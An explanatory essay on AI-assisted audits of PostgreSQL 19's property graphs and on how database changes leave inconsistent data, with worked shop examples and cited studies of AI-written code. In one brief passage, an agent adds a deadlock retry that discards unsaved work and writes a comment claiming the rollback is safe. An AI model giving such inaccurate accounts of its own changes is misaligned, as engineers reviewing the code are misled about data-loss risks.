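| The command for altering graphs accepts ordinary tables | Dunstan's audit with Opus 5 | Freund called it serious but easy to fix |
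| Graph queries don't lock the underlying tables | Freund, by reading the code | Bapat agreed but couldn't reproduce any harm |
| Users can add labels without the usual permission check | Freund's second AI review | Freund checked it by hand |
| `FOR UPDATE` locks nothing | Claude, for Parragi | Parragi had not yet checked it by hand |
| Later commands break conditions checked at creation | Haas | Haas gave examples |

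This is only weak evidence that models can't diagnose a design, because Freund asked for a short review, Parragi asked for combinations that failed, and nobody reported asking a model why the faults were so similar. It does show that a long list of accurate findings isn't enough to explain the faults. Somebody had to consider the findings together and decide whether to keep repairing the feature or withdraw it.

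The developers also had reasons besides the models' findings to remove the feature. Freund's first questions came from reading code for another purpose, and Lane's concern was about repairs already under discussion. At the end of August, the PostgreSQL wiki's *PostgreSQL 19 Open Items* listed two unresolved problems with property graphs besides the ones in Freund's thread. Without AI, the developers might still have removed the feature, but they would have had much less evidence in the two weeks they took to decide.

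The episode tests AI only as an auditor. In the discussion that Haas started, Daniel Gustafsson pointed out that people had written, reviewed and tested most, if not all, of version 19's large features before AI tools were nearly as good as they are now. Nobody knows whether an agent that built property graphs from the same standard would have left the same gaps. If it had also run Parragi's combinations as it worked, it would have had a good chance of finding some of the gaps before anyone reviewed the code. The episode isn't a fair test of design documents either, because there is no sign that anyone had listed the later commands that could invalidate a graph, even though the developers had a detailed standard and two years of review.

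### More fixes and a late release

Repairs to property graphs were part of a larger increase. *Postgres 19 is late, and it's AI's fault* (Haas, 2026), published on 30 October, compares the number of commits between 8 April and 25 September in 2025 and 2026.

| Where the commits went | 2025 | 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development version | 1,037 | 1,443 | 39% |
| Version about to be released | 724 | 1,169 | 61% |
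| Version released the year before | 248 | 433 | 75% |

Developers usually fix a bug in the development version first, then copy the fix to the older versions that need it. Subtracting the second row from the first leaves 313 commits in 2025 and 274 in 2026 that went only into the development version. New work therefore fell slightly, while the number of copied fixes rose sharply.

The last row is probably the clearest sign of what happened. The second row seems to include commits from before the upcoming version split off from the development version, so it depends partly on when the split took place. The last row doesn't have this problem, and it counts changes to software already in use, so mistakes in version 19's new features can't explain the increase.

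Haas attributes the rise to the many people who now use AI to find and report bugs in PostgreSQL. He doesn't count how many of the fixes began with an AI report, so the figures alone can't prove it, but he works on the project and sees the reports arrive. He also thinks the extra fixes explain the late removals, all three made between 27 August and 15 September. Models can draft repairs, but some are wrong or don't meet the project's standards, and a person has to review each one. Developers who were busy with security problems and old bugs had less time to review new features. An audit that finds faults faster than people can repair them may therefore delay the discovery of a fault that needs human judgement.

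Some developers would rather have delayed the release than removed features. Postgres Weekly's *Postgres 19 loses SQL/PGQ (and its release date)* (2026) quotes Joshua Drake, who suggested waiting until spring 2027. David Rowley argued instead that the project should remove features more readily this year because developers had less time to repair them.

Over the past decade, major versions of PostgreSQL had come out between mid-September and mid-October, but by 15 October version 19 had only reached its first release candidate, a nearly final version for testing. PostgreSQL Global Development Group's *PostgreSQL 19 RC 1 Released!* (2026) announced that there would be a second candidate, because a large batch of fixes was due in November and the release team wanted them in version 19 from the start. The group released that batch on 12 November. It fixed 52 security vulnerabilities and more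 than 140 other bugs across all supported versions.

The PostgreSQL Global Development Group's *PostgreSQL 19 Released!* (2026) confirmed the final release on 19 November, about five weeks after the end of the usual release window. The release includes REPACK but not property graphs. Bapat is collecting the reported faults for another attempt, starting with how PostgreSQL should record a graph's dependencies. According to Neon's *SQL/PGQ has been reverted from PostgreSQL 19*, property graphs could return in version 20 at the earliest, which Neon expects in September 2027.

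## How can a change leave inconsistent data that tests and reviewers do not see?

A change can leave inconsistent data when every write succeeds but the results contradict one another. A database accepts any row that satisfies its declared rules. If a program marks an item as cancelled but doesn't update the order's total, each value is still legal on its own, so the database accepts the change and reports no error. The order is now in an inconsistent state, meaning its stored data breaks an invariant, whether or not anyone has noticed.

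The first symptom of inconsistent data may appear weeks later, in a program that works correctly. The fault is often in code that nobody changed, so it isn't in the diff. PostgreSQL's leftover graph property was one such fault.

### One order, two wrong totals

Suppose an order in the online shop has three items at $20 each and a stored total of $60. An agent adds single-item cancellation to the web page. When a customer cancels an item there, the program marks the item as cancelled, subtracts $20 from the total and returns one unit to stock.

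An older screen in the admin tool lets support staff set the status of any item. The agent didn't change that screen, so cancelling an item there only changes its status.

| Where someone cancels one item | Correct total | Stored total | Units returned to stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | $40 | $40 | 1 |
| Admin tool | $40 | $60 | 0 |

The nightly invoice job reads the stored total and bills the customer $60, which is $20 too much. An engineer who investigates the complaint will probably start with the invoice job and find nothing wrong with it.

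A total can also go wrong when every program follows the rule. Suppose two people who share an account each cancel a different item on the web page at the same moment:

| Step | First session | Second session | Stored total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads $60 | | $60 |
| 2 | | Reads $60 | $60 |
| 3 | Writes 60 − 20 = $40 | | $40 |
| 4 | | Writes 60 − 20 = $40 | $40 |

The correct total is $20 because only one item remains. The second write overwrote the first, a fault called a lost update.

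Putting each cancellation in a transaction doesn't necessarily prevent this. A transaction makes a group of writes take effect together or not at all, but a setting called the isolation level determines how well simultaneous transactions are kept apart. At PostgreSQL's default level, Read Committed, both sessions can still read $60. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Ad Hoc Transactions in Web Applications* that PostgreSQL prevents lost updates at the next stricter level, Repeatable Read, while MySQL prevents them only at Serializable, the strictest.

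A simpler fix is to let the database do the subtraction, with `UPDATE orders SET total = total - 20` for that order. The second session then waits for the first to finish and subtracts from $40.

### How often people make these mistakes

Human programmers have made both mistakes for years. Bailis and colleagues examined 67 open-source applications built with Ruby on Rails, a web framework. According to The Morning Paper's summary of their study, *Feral Concurrency Control* (2015), validations, which are rules in application code that check a record before the program saves it, were 13.6 times as common as transactions. The researchers found no application that had changed the database's default isolation level.

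"Feral Concurrency Control" reports that 86.9% of the uses of Rails' built-in validations remain correct when several users insert records at once, but only 36.6% when users delete records. Uniqueness is one of the rules that fail, because two requests can each look for a customer with the same email address, find none, and insert one. In a stress test, a uniqueness validation cut the number of duplicates roughly tenfold but still let about 700 through. A unique index in the database would have rejected them.

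Tang and colleagues examined 91 places in eight popular web applications where developers had written their own code to keep simultaneous operations from interfering with each other. They found faults in 53, of which 28 had severe consequences, such as charging customers the wrong amount. Developers who recognise the danger therefore often still fail to prevent it. The study doesn't show how often ordinary code is wrong, because it covers only places where someone had tried to coordinate simultaneous operations.

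One of the applications, the online-shop program Spree, had almost the same fault as the admin tool. Its code for requests that return web pages used locks to stop simultaneous operations from interfering with each other. Separate code performed the same operations for requests that return JSON, but it lacked the locks. A request through one route could therefore interfere with one through the other and leave inconsistent data.

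Another fault in Spree would be hard to spot even in a diff. The code locked a row with `SELECT ... FOR UPDATE` outside a transaction, so the database released the lock as soon as the statement finished. A reader who sees the word "lock" or this statement will probably assume that the lock protects the lines below.

Models make similar mistakes even when they are given the rules. In the SQL experiment in *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, 15 of the 60 responses to prompts that listed every constraint checked the data first and raised an error if the write would break a rule. Another transaction can change the data between the check and the write unless the code also takes a suitable lock. Only one of the 60 used PostgreSQL's general solution, running at the Serializable isolation level and retrying after a conflict.

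Another 40 responses put the condition inside the write, so that a forbidden change altered no rows and raised no error. For example, the shop's statement might cancel an item only if it hasn't shipped. If the program doesn't check how many rows changed, it could go on to refund an item that has already shipped.

### Writes that belong together

The shop's cancellation code has to update the item, the order total and the stock count. If the server restarts after the first update, the order stays half-changed unless all three updates are in one transaction.

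*Safe by Accident* (Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar, 2026) measured how well AI-written code survives such interruptions. Ten models wrote 9,100 solutions to 24 everyday backend tasks. The researchers stopped each working solution just before each database, file or email operation, ran it again as an operator would, and inspected the data left behind.

They did this in two modes of sqlite3, Python's library for the SQLite database. In the default mode, the library opens a transaction before the first write, even if the code doesn't explicitly open one. In autocommit mode, it saves each statement's changes immediately unless the code opens its own transaction. One model-written function gives a customer credit for an order of 50 and then marks the order as refunded. The table shows what happens if the function stops between the two steps.

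| Mode | After the crash | After the second run |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Credit 0, order paid | Credit 50, order refunded |
| Autocommit | Credit 50, order paid | Credit 100, order refunded |

The same code can pass every functional test and keep data consistent after a crash in one database mode but not in another. Mahmud and colleagues tested database solutions that models had written from an ordinary prompt. Of the solutions that no crash left half-updated in the default mode, 54% left half-updated data in autocommit mode. The share ranged from 26% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 77% for Qwen3-Coder-30B. This matters in practice because Django uses autocommit by default.

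About 70% of the working database solutions contained no transaction control. Another 12% used Python's `with conn:` block, which looks like a transaction but doesn't open one in autocommit mode, and 73% of those were safe only because of the library's default. None of the solutions that explicitly began a transaction depended on that default.

The stronger models could usually write safe code when asked. Of the database code that appeared safe, 54% relied on the default, and adding a sentence about crashes and repeated runs to the prompt reduced that share to 24%. The four models accessed through online services repaired 85–98% of unsafe code on the first attempt when told that testing had found a crash problem in it.

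The tasks aren't a random sample of real software, and the study has no human comparison. Each solution was a single answer, written without tests or tools. An agent that ran its own tests might do better, but if it ran them only in the default mode, it would get the same misleading pass.

A real system can leave inconsistent data without crashing. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) describes a marketing system that saved a queue of messages before a later step applied the usual checks. If that step failed, another process could still send the queued messages, and a customer might receive the same one twice. The fix grouped the two steps so that if the second failed, the first was also undone.

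### Effects that happen twice

A program often retries when it gets no reply, but a missing reply doesn't prove that the work failed. Suppose the shop asks its payment company to refund $20, the company does so, and the reply gets lost. If the shop sends the request again, the customer receives $40. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) warns that if a write isn't safe to repeat, an automatic retry turns every lost acknowledgement into a duplicate. The paper studies agents' own use of tools, but the same applies to the code they write.

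The repair for the lost update, `total = total - 20`, gives the wrong total if the shop runs it twice for one cancellation. The total falls from $60 to $20 instead of $40. The program can avoid this by marking the item as cancelled and subtracting the $20 in one transaction, and only if the item wasn't already cancelled. A second run then changes nothing.

Rolling back a database transaction does not undo an email or a payment that a program has already sent. Programs therefore label each such request with an idempotency key, which stays the same on every retry, so that the receiver acts on the request only once. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) notes that this works only if the receiving system supports such keys. If it doesn't, the program can check before retrying whether the action has already happened, but simultaneous requests can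 still produce duplicates.

In one task, Mahmud and colleagues wrote in the prompt that the email client accepted an idempotency key, but many solutions didn't use one. Across all tasks that combined a database with an outside effect, such as an email or a file, 60% of working solutions were unsafe even in the default mode.

The key also has to stay the same after a restart. Some solutions built it from the current time, so a second run within the same second reused the key, but a run one second later created a new key and repeated the work. A test that retries immediately would pass and miss the bug. A key made from the order number, the item number and the word "cancel" would stay the same no matter how long the program waited before retrying.

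Retries can lose work as well as repeat it. In Pinto's account, an agent added a retry for deadlocks, in which two transactions each wait for a lock the other holds. Between attempts, the new code rolled back the whole transaction, which discarded earlier unsaved work. The agent wrote in a code comment that the rollback was safe.

### Old rows, copied values and missing filters

Suppose the shop previously let customers cancel only whole orders, and marked those orders as cancelled. The new feature adds a status to every item, and the migration sets it to "active" for all existing items, including those in cancelled orders. A sales report that now adds up active items will count the cancelled orders as revenue. With 1,000 such orders of $60 each, the report overstates revenue by $60,000.

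A test that begins with an empty database has no old orders, so it can't expose the fault. Explain Analyze's *Testing Your Database, Part 1*, an engineer's essay, argues that running migrations on an empty database checks little beyond their syntax. A migration can also lose data. *AptMQL-Bench* (2026), which has agents move data from SQLite to the document database MongoDB, warns that an agent may miss columns in a wide table or leave out a whole table because it considers the data obsolete.

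Copied values become inconsistent when a program updates the original but not the copy. After a cancellation, the shop's cached summary might still show three items and $60. The error disappears when the cache expires, unless another program has already saved a refund calculated from the old total. Mastodon, a social network program that Tang and colleagues studied, keeps posts in one database and the lists of posts on users' timelines in another. Because a lock could expire too early, deleted posts sometimes stayed on followers' timelines.

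A query can return wrong results even when the stored rows are correct. Soft deletion, in which a program marks a row as deleted but keeps it, creates this risk. If the shop's CSV export doesn't exclude cancelled items, the accountants receive a file that shows $60 of sales for an order worth $40. Once they load the file into their own system, the wrong figure is stored there too.

Explain Analyze gives an invented but realistic example in which a query adds up each user's orders, excluding deleted users but including deleted orders. A reviewer sees a filter for deleted rows and approves the query.

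The same omission is more dangerous in a system that keeps several companies' data in shared tables. Each query needs a tenant filter, a condition that restricts it to one company's data. Without the filter, a read can reveal another company's orders and an update can change them. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) examined publicly deployed applications built largely by prompting AI and found at least one vulnerability in 91.0% of them. Broken access control, which includes missing tenant filters, was among the main problems, but the 91.0% figure doesn't show how common missing filters are.

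### Who would notice?

No study has compared tests, reviewers and agents on all these faults, so the table below is a judgement based on how each fault arises.

| Fault | Ordinary test | Reader of the changed lines | Agent running the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another program skips the rule | Only if it uses that program and checks the total | Unlikely, because that program isn't in the diff | Only if it thinks to try that program |
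| Two sessions overwrite each other | No, if it sends one request at a time | Possibly, if the read and write are both visible | Unlikely, unless it makes the sessions overlap |
| Related writes aren't in one transaction | No, unless something interrupts it | Possibly, but code can look like a transaction without being one | Only if it stops the program between writes |
| Old rows keep their old meaning | No, if the database starts empty | Only if they know how the old rows look | Possibly, with a copy of real data |
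| A copied value is out of date | Only if it reads the copy after the change | Unlikely, if other code makes the copy | Possibly, if it compares both values |
| A query lacks a filter | Only if the test data include rows it should exclude | Possibly in a new query, but not in an unchanged one | Only if it knows the right answer |
| A retry repeats an effect | No, if the first request always succeeds | Possibly, if they ask what a lost reply would do | Only if it simulates a lost reply |

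A reviewer reading the changed lines is most likely to find a fault when it is in the diff. An agent running the program can also find faults outside the diff, but it has to create the conditions that trigger them. Warszawski and Bailis (2017) point out in *ACIDRain* that light traffic hides many faults caused by simultaneous requests, and warn that an attacker can trigger them deliberately.

Ordinary tests can miss failures that depend on timing, as they did in Pinto's marketing system. The tests ran 84% of the system's lines of code, and the agent could use a local copy of the application and database. The agent's first diagnosis was still wrong in all five database incidents that depended on simultaneous activity. These failures appeared only under production load, and the agent couldn't inspect the live database directly. This is one engineer's account of one system. Most of the agent's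 requests also went to a cheaper open-weight model, so a stronger model might have needed fewer attempts.

An agent can run a program and still misread the result. In *Can AI agents build real Stripe integrations?*, Liang and Ho tested agents on software that uses Stripe, a payments company. Ftrain quotes a passage in which some agents sent requests about nonexistent customers, received errors, and concluded that their code worked because the errors were well formed. A more successful agent created valid test data first.

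Most published scores for agents give little information about stored data. *BackendForge* (2026) checks each service only through its replies to web requests. *EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) uses a browser to judge applications that agents extend over ten requests. Agents consistently scored lower on making a new feature work with earlier ones than on the new feature itself. Even so, a browser check can miss a wrong row in the database if the screen looks correct.

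The benchmark in *FullStack-Agent* examines the database by comparing log entries with the actions on screen and taking a snapshot of each table's columns and first five rows. If the sixth row of an orders table has the wrong total, the snapshot won't include it.

### Rules that the database enforces

The most dependable check is a constraint, a rule declared in the database itself. A unique constraint rejects a second customer with the same email address, and a foreign key rejects an item that refers to a nonexistent order. These rules apply to every program that writes to the table, including any the agent overlooked.

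A constraint on the order total is harder to write. PostgreSQL's `CHECK` constraint can examine only one row, so it can reject a negative total but can't compare the total with the items in another table. It also can't normally restrict how a value changes. For example, a constraint that permits the statuses "active" and "cancelled" doesn't prevent someone from changing a cancelled item back to active.

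The SQL standard includes general assertions, which can cover several tables. According to *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, Oracle 26ai is the only major database system that supports them, and its support has significant limitations. A trigger can also compare tables, but at the Read Committed isolation level, two transactions can both pass its check because neither can read the other's uncommitted change.

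The shop could avoid the problem by not storing a total. A database view could add up the uncancelled items whenever a program needs the total, so it would always match them. The calculation would take time on every read, and the shop might still need to store the amount it originally charged.

### Checking the data that is already there

If the shop keeps the stored total, it can search for orders that break the invariant. A query that compares two records of the same fact is called a reconciliation query. This one works in PostgreSQL:

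```sql
SELECT o.id,
       o.total AS stored_total,
       COALESCE(SUM(i.price), 0) AS correct_total
FROM orders o
LEFT JOIN items i
  ON i.order_id = o.id
 AND i.status <> 'cancelled'
GROUP BY o.id, o.total
HAVING o.total IS DISTINCT FROM COALESCE(SUM(i.price), 0);
```

After the admin tool cancels one item, the query returns a stored total of 60 and a correct total of 40. After the two simultaneous cancellations, it returns 40 and 20. The condition on cancelled items belongs in the `LEFT JOIN` because, in a `WHERE` clause, it would make the query skip any order whose items were all cancelled, even if the stored total were still 60.

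The shop should run this query just before the nightly invoice job, so that it can hold back any incorrect invoices. Discourse, a forum program that Tang and colleagues studied, runs a similar routine every twelve hours to find and repair broken references. The researchers question whether such routines are enough to make all the data consistent again.

A reconciliation query shows that two values disagree, but somebody still has to find out which is wrong. It also misses errors that affect both values. The old cancelled orders from the migration would pass, because their items are all marked "active" and add up to the stored total. Finding a double refund requires another query that compares refunds with cancelled items. To check the stock count, the shop would need a record of every delivery, sale and return, since the current count doesn't show how many units there should be.

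An agent that writes both a feature and the query that checks its data can build the same misunderstanding into both, just as it can with a feature and its tests. Someone should therefore write down the invariant before the agent writes either.

### Making rare failures happen

A concurrent test for the shop would start two cancellations together and check that the total ends at $20. Repeating the test may still not expose the error. If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing the harmful timing, 100 independent attempts have only a 63% chance of producing it at least once. Raising that chance to 99% takes about 500 attempts.

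An engineer can instead pause the first session after it reads the total, start the second, and let both finish. If the program uses locks correctly, the second session will wait, so the test has to allow for the wait. The test should also use the same database system and isolation level as production.

Crashes need a similar test. Mahmud and colleagues recommend repeating each crash test in a stricter setting, such as autocommit, to find out whether the code is safe without the library's help. Their method stops the program just before each write, so finding a dangerous moment doesn't depend on luck. But it tests only those stopping points and doesn't simulate a power failure that damages the files.

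### Comparing data before and after a change

In a dump-and-restore comparison, an engineer backs up a database to a file, restores it into an empty database, and compares the two. The comparison can reveal missing tables, rows and other objects, and would have exposed the property graphs that PostgreSQL's backup program left out without warning. It can't reveal a wrong order total, because a faithful backup contains the same wrong number.

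A migration needs a different comparison because it changes the data on purpose. *AptMQL-Bench* describes a script that guesses where each source column ended up and flags every source value that has no match there. A person then decides which cases are real losses. The script can detect a forgotten column, but not a value that arrived intact with the wrong meaning. For example, a price might match even though the new system treats it as including tax and the old one didn't.

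A staged migration gives the team more time to find such problems. Suppose the shop wants to replace its stored total with a new column:

1. Add the new column and keep the old one.
2. Change the programs to write both.
3. Fill in the new column for old orders.
4. Compare the two columns regularly until they agree.
5. Switch the programs that read the total to the new column, one at a time.
6. Remove the old column after nothing uses it.

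Until the shop removes the old column, comparing it with the new one can expose a program that someone forgot to update. If the admin tool still writes only the old column, the next comparison will show a difference, and the shop can repair the tool while the old value is still available. This works only for programs that run during the comparison period. A report that the accountants produce once a year could still depend on the old column months after the shop removes it.
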